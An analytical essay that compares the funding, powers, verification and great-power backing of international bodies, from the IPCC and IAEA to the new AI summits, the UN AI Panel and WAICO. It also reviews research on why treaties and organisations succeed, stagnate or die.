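An international body can be weak because it lacks the money for the work its members have given it, as WHO did in 2025, or because it has little effect on what governments and companies do. These weaknesses do not always occur together. The IPCC has had great influence with very little money, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), with four staff and no inspectors, is weak in both ways.

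The table compares the AI bodies with the older institutions. Budgets that cover two or three years appear as yearly averages.

| Body | Main source of money | Latest annual budget | Largest donor | Legal power | Power to verify | Benefit to members | Leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | dues | $3.45 billion | US, 22% | dues are binding | none | a vote and a forum | US owes $1.3 billion |
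| IPCC | donations | $11.7 million (2027) | US, 30% since 1989, nothing in 2025 | none | none | agreed science for climate talks | US has left, China takes part |
| Montreal Protocol and its fund | agreed shares from richer parties | $232 million | US, Japan and Germany have paid most | binding cuts | national reports, air measurements | trade, and money for poorer parties | US and China both inside |
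| IAEA | dues, some donations | €442 million | US, about a quarter | binding safeguards | inspectors | civilian technology, information about rivals | both inside, their weapons exempt |
| BWC | dues | $1.1 million (2017) | US, about 22% | binding ban | none | rivals' promise to give up germ weapons | both inside, US rejected inspections |
| Chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) | dues | €67 million (2017) | US, about 22% | binding ban | inspectors | trade, destruction of rivals' stocks | both inside |
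| WHO | mostly earmarked donations | $2.1 billion | US, until it left | binding health rules | only if the host agrees | outbreak warnings, advice | US has left, China inside |
| Global Fund | pledges | $3.8 billion | US, 41% of 2025 pledges | none | hired auditors | grants, seats for donors | US still pays |
| GPAI before its merger | equal voluntary shares | €1.6 million for the secretariat | Canada, France and Japan paid for centres | none | none | joint projects | US inside, China outside |
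| AI summits | host government | nearly CHF 6 million (2027) | the host | none | none | publicity, a say in the text | each has refused a declaration |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | UN staff, donations | unpublished | unpublished | none | none | advice, a seat | US opposed the Panel, China supported it |
| Global Fund on AI (proposed) | donations | none yet, target $3 billion in all | no pledges | none | undecided | grants | no commitment from either |
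| WAICO | Chinese offers | unpublished | China, perhaps 75% | treaty without limits on AI | none known | training, a second supplier | China leads, US outside |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | existing secretariat | no separate figure | not applicable | binding once in force | governments' own reports | common legal standards | US signed only, China outside |
| US–China deal on AI incidents | needs very little | none | not applicable | no limits on AI | none | early warning | both inside |
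| White House Accord | companies | no common budget | not applicable | voluntary | auditors hired by companies | government goodwill | US only |

Two of these budgets need careful interpretation because a quarter of WHO's was unfunded in May 2026 and nearly half of the ozone fund's money was left over from earlier rounds.

### Unreliable funding

Unreliable funding explains much of what these bodies fail to do from year to year. WHO lost a quarter of its staff around the time its largest donor left, GPAI could not keep its employees, and the BWC lost a day of formal meetings because of late payments. Mandatory dues only partly solve the problem, since the UN has run short of cash even though nearly every country is legally bound to pay.

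How a body is funded explains much less about its authority. The Global Fund depends entirely on pledges, yet it has the largest budget in the table. The BWC receives assessed contributions but has almost no capacity. The IPCC relied on donations while its reports became the standard account of climate science.

The smallest bodies probably lack money because governments either place little value on their work or expect someone else to pay. The IPCC needs about CHF 2 million more a year, and GPAI's whole secretariat cost less than that, so any large government could easily cover either amount. This reasoning does not apply to WHO or to a $3 billion AI fund, which cost enough to make even a willing government hesitate.

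### Mandates without powers

The BWC, GPAI, the AI summits and the UN's Panel all fit the second explanation, because none of them can compel states to act. But the IPCC and the Global Fund have no legal power over states either. A science panel would gain little from such power, and a fund can put pressure on states by stopping payments.

Bodies with formal powers have also struggled to get governments to comply. WHO can declare an emergency against the wishes of the affected country, but many governments ignored its travel advice in 2020. The IAEA has some of the strongest inspection rights of any international body and still lost access to Iran's bombed enrichment plants.

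A body's powers matter most when it is meant to restrain states. The chemical and biological weapons treaties ban comparable weapons and have nearly the same members, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors who could watch governments destroy their stockpiles.

### Opposition by leading states

Soviet opposition helped defeat the Baruch Plan for nuclear energy, and American opposition ended the talks on inspections for the BWC. The United States has also left WHO and the IPCC and voted against appointing the UN's AI Panel. These cases fit the third explanation well.

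Support from the leading powers is not enough on its own. The United States was a member of GPAI, which still achieved little, and both the United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration, which created no obligations. Some bodies also need that support more than others. The IPCC and the Panel can publish without American help, but no agency can inspect American data centres unless the US government lets it in.

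*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (Borzyskowski and Vabulas) examines countries' exits from international organisations between 1815 and 2014. A single exit often did little harm, but several exits raised the risk that an organisation would die. The departure of a region's dominant state could prompt reform or lead countries to rejoin. These findings are mildly reassuring for bodies that the United States has left, although the data end before it announced its departure from 66 organisations in one day. Survival is also a low standard, since the IPCC will probably survive without the United States, but American officials will no longer be approving its findings.

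### No benefit from joining

Governments join and pay more readily when they get something that outsiders do not. The ozone and chemical treaties protected members' trade, the IAEA offered nuclear technology, and the Global Fund gives donors a share of the votes. All four have had substantial budgets for decades. In Scott Barrett's account of the ozone treaty, such benefits keep countries in an agreement that nobody can force them to obey.

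Whether a body can limit its benefits to governments that join or pay matters more than how large those benefits are. The IPCC's reports are very useful to governments, but a government that pays nothing can read them too. The same is true of the UN Panel's reports and most of WHO's outbreak warnings. China, however, can reserve WAICO's training places for members.

The BWC is a different kind of exception. It has 189 parties even though they have argued for decades about the scientific cooperation it promises. Joining requires very little of a state, so the treaty's large membership is weak evidence of commitment. The same caution applies to the attendance of nearly 170 states at the UN's first Dialogue on AI.

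### A problem that is hard to verify

Germs multiply and AI models can be copied, so inspectors cannot account for either as they account for plutonium. This explanation fits the BWC and the proposals for an AI inspectorate. But the OPCW inspects ordinary chemical plants, which are also dual-use, and IAEA inspectors have to work with large measurement errors. Inspection therefore depends on both how much uncertainty there is and how much governments will accept.

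The Panel and GPAI are weak for reasons unrelated to verification, since their members made no promises that anyone needed to check. The difficulty of inspecting data centres therefore hardly explains why governments failed to fund a science panel.

Each of the five explanations has clear exceptions on its own, but strong backing from leading states and benefits that outsiders cannot get for free fit the cases better when combined. The ozone fund, the IAEA, the OPCW and the Global Fund each had both. GPAI had American support but few exclusive benefits, and the UN's Panel has neither. The IPCC and WHO fit less well because both have had real influence, but both are short of money and much of what they produce is free to everyone.

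### Why governments use some assessments and ignore others

Science panels need a separate explanation because their influence depends on persuasion. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared assessments on subjects such as climate, acid rain and water. They concluded that an assessment influences people who find it salient, credible and legitimate. It is salient if it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time. It is credible if they trust the evidence and the experts, and legitimate if they think the process considered their interests and views fairly.

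Users make these judgements, so one government may accept a report that another dismisses. More than a thousand scientists contributed to the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, but their expertise alone did not give governments in the biodiversity treaty a reason to act on it. Those governments had not asked for the assessment and made little use of it.

Improving one quality can also damage another. Line-by-line approval makes IPCC summaries more legitimate to governments, but the delay can make them less salient, and some scientists think the process makes them less credible. The UN's AI Panel can publish much faster, but no negotiation depends on its findings. The dispute over its donors threatens its credibility, and the US government has rejected its legitimacy, though most other governments that voted accepted it.

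Mitchell and colleagues relied on case studies, which can show how an assessment gained or lost influence but not how much each quality contributed. This approach also risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to call a report salient after governments have used it.

### Do treaties work better with penalties?

Statistical studies cover many more institutions in less detail. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. They converted the results to a common scale to compare, for example, a change in trade with a change in child labour. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

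Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Larger negotiating forums also tended to produce weaker results, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text until everyone could accept it.

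The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, specified before the analysis that treaties would be compared by subject, enforcement and number of countries, so the team is less likely to have searched the data for a striking pattern. But the analysis covered only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Researchers tend to study treaties that have good data, and an average can hide a success as large as the ozone treaty's.

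The finding on oversight suggests that reports and reviews achieve little by themselves, which fits the BWC, where nobody checks the yearly declarations. It does not show that inspection is useless when someone can act on the result. Under the ozone treaty, for example, a committee examines national reports and the parties can suspend a country's trading rights.

### Independence on paper and in practice

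Penalties matter less for organisations that mainly deliver services or advice. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) examines why some of these perform better than others, using ratings of 53 organisations by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments. The governments had judged whether each organisation achieved its aims, spent money well and listened to the people it served. More than three-quarters of the organisations worked on development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health.

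Lall measured each organisation's independence from governments twice, once from its formal rules and once from its accounts and a survey of its leaders. An organisation scored higher if its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda for meetings. It also scored higher if members decided by majority vote and if some of its money came from sources other than governments.

Organisations that were independent in practice had clearly better ratings in five of the six comparisons, while formal independence made no clear difference in any of them. The two measures were only loosely correlated (0.35) because governments often ignore their own rules. Lall's explanation is that governments create an organisation for a shared purpose and later try to use it for national ones.

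The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), both food agencies in Rome, each had about 4,000 full-time staff and almost every country as a member. Among the 50 organisations that Britain and Australia had assessed, the WFP had the eighth-highest rating and the FAO had the fifth-lowest. The FAO's constitution lets its head propose programmes and its members decide most matters by majority, but in practice committees of governments write the main proposals and members decide almost everything by consensus. WFP staff, by contrast, write their own plans and budget. During the Cold War, they won approval for projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite opposition from the United States, the WFP's largest donor.

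The WFP is rated higher than the FAO even though it relies on voluntary contributions, which are less secure than the dues the FAO's members pay. This is further evidence that dues are not the main source of an agency's strength.

Good performance might also earn an organisation more independence. Lall tested for this by using the technical difficulty of an organisation's work to predict its independence, reasoning that governments find it harder to interfere in work they do not understand. The result held, but the test assumes that technical difficulty affects performance only through independence, which he could not prove. The performance ratings came from five rich donors, though surveys that included developing countries broadly agreed. According to the University of Oxford, Lall argues in a later book that organisations keep their independence partly through strong alliances with groups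 outside government.

By Lall's measure, the UN's AI Panel is quite independent. Its members choose what to write, no government can veto a report, and one known donor is a private foundation. The IPCC would score low, because governments agree its outlines by consensus and provide most of its money. Yet the IPCC has had far more influence than the AI Panel, which first met in March 2026. Part of the reason is that the IPCC has existed much longer, but influence also depends on whether governments want the advice, and independence cannot guarantee that.

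### Organisations that exist but do little

Many international organisations keep operating without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted one as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much with one another as their size, distance and shared language would predict. If it still operated but its members traded less than that, she called it a "zombie". About 52% were alive, 38% zombies and 10% dead.

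Gray found that organisations did better when their staff had real independence and when their headquarters was in a city where skilled people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for working in difficult places. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was relatively prosperous in the 1960s, but its later poverty and crime made senior posts hard to fill.

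The study covers only organisations that promote trade. Its measure of success does not suit a science panel or an arms treaty, because nobody can calculate an expected level of output for either. A difficult city may also be a sign of a poor or unstable region, but Gray found similar results when she compared organisations within the same region, which eases that concern.

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, is more forgiving of inactivity, because regular meetings can preserve an organisation's legal authority and working habits until governments want to use them again. She also separates organisations that lack capable staff from those whose members do not want them to do more. This distinction is useful for the BWC, because more staff would help it process reports and organise meetings but could not make Russia, Iran and the United States agree on verification.

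### Which organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examines 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them ended within ten years of founding. Governments formally dissolved some and let others fade away. Forty merged with another organisation or became part of one, which is roughly what happened to GPAI after four years.

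Organisations that had many members or a global reach, or that did technical work, were more likely to survive. Of the 47 that existed when the First World War began, 16 no longer existed by 1929, including only 2 of the 19 technical ones. The survivors included the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, which now helps run the UN Panel's secretariat. A large membership may protect an organisation because some members still need it when others lose interest. Success may also explain large membership, since successful organisations attract members.

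These results are only a loose guide to the UN's AI bodies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out organisations created by other organisations, as the Panel and the Dialogue were. She cites earlier research that found such bodies died more often between 1981 and 1992. She also did not compare budgets or voting rules. WAICO is closer to the organisations she studied because governments founded it by treaty. It is also very young, and about half the deaths she recorded came within twenty years of founding.

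Her findings on size seem to conflict with those of Hoffman and colleagues, who found weaker effects from treaties negotiated in larger forums, but the two studies measure different things. A large membership can help an organisation survive while making it harder for members to agree on anything demanding, as the BWC's history suggests.

### Strong institutions as a result of commitment

The most serious objection to learning from successful institutions is that their design may not have caused their success. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that governments choose treaties they expect to keep. They were answering scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states usually obey treaties even without penalties. Chayes and Chayes attributed most breaches to unclear rules, a lack of capacity or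 unexpected social and economic change, and recommended help and discussion over punishment.

Downs and colleagues replied that states may comply with treaties because the treaties require little. They illustrated this with the story of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras with less rehearsal time make no more mistakes than others and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

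They therefore measured a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create greater temptations to cheat, so they need stronger penalties. Suppose a country gains *g* by cheating once, and the other members then stop cooperating with it for *T* years, which costs it *c* a year. If it values each year's losses at 95% of the previous year's, cheating does not pay when:

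*g* ≤ *c*(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ)

Suppose that under a shallow treaty a country gains 10 by cheating and 4 a year by cooperating. Three years of punishment are enough to deter cheating. If a deeper treaty doubles the yearly benefit of cooperation to 8 but raises the gain from cheating to 60, the punishment must last ten years. In the paper's own example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A 5% cut needs a punishment of only two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

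This argument also casts doubt on the statistical studies. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signing rather than from later legal steps. They suggest that negotiation itself changes governments' behaviour, but governments may sign when they are about to change anyway.

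Several of the cases support the argument made by Downs and colleagues. Many armed forces doubted the value of germ weapons before giving them up. The United States estimated that it would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Governments created the UN's AI Panel on terms that did not raise their dues, and companies wrote their own safety frameworks after the Seoul summit.

Gray answers part of the objection. She doubts that governments would rent offices and hire staff for organisations they expected to fail, and her results held after she accounted for how similarly members voted at the UN. The argument about offices and staff is more convincing for a trade organisation with its own building than for a panel of volunteers, since a government that wants to look cooperative may find a cheap and harmless body useful.

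### What the cases can show against it

The ozone treaty is the best evidence that a treaty's design can change what states are willing to do, because China, India and South Korea joined only after the other parties had created the fund and begun to restrict trade with non-parties. Parties also agreed to deeper cuts as substitutes appeared, but the substitutes made those cuts cheaper, so the later rules may have been less demanding than they seem.

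The OPCW is a second example. The chemical treaty's trade rules created support among American companies that might not otherwise have existed, and majority voting later let members expand the organisation's work over Russian and Iranian objections. But Washington and Moscow already wanted to destroy their old weapons when they accepted both sets of rules, which is the prior commitment Downs and colleagues have in mind.

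These cases can show that institutions sometimes affect governments that were reluctant at first, but not how often this happens or whether the same design would have worked without the support of the strongest states. The table has 16 rows, too few to cover the 32 possible combinations of five explanations that each either apply or do not. Many of the features also occur together. For example, parties created the ozone treaty's fund in 1990, the year its first trade restrictions took effect, and the OPCW has both inspectors and majority voting.

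The sample is also biased because the older institutions are famous ones that lasted, while proposals that governments rejected are easier to overlook. In 1946, for instance, FAO staff proposed a World Food Board with an emergency reserve, and the main food-exporting countries blocked it because they feared lower prices. A fair test of design would need many such failures, including well-designed bodies that powerful governments refused to create.
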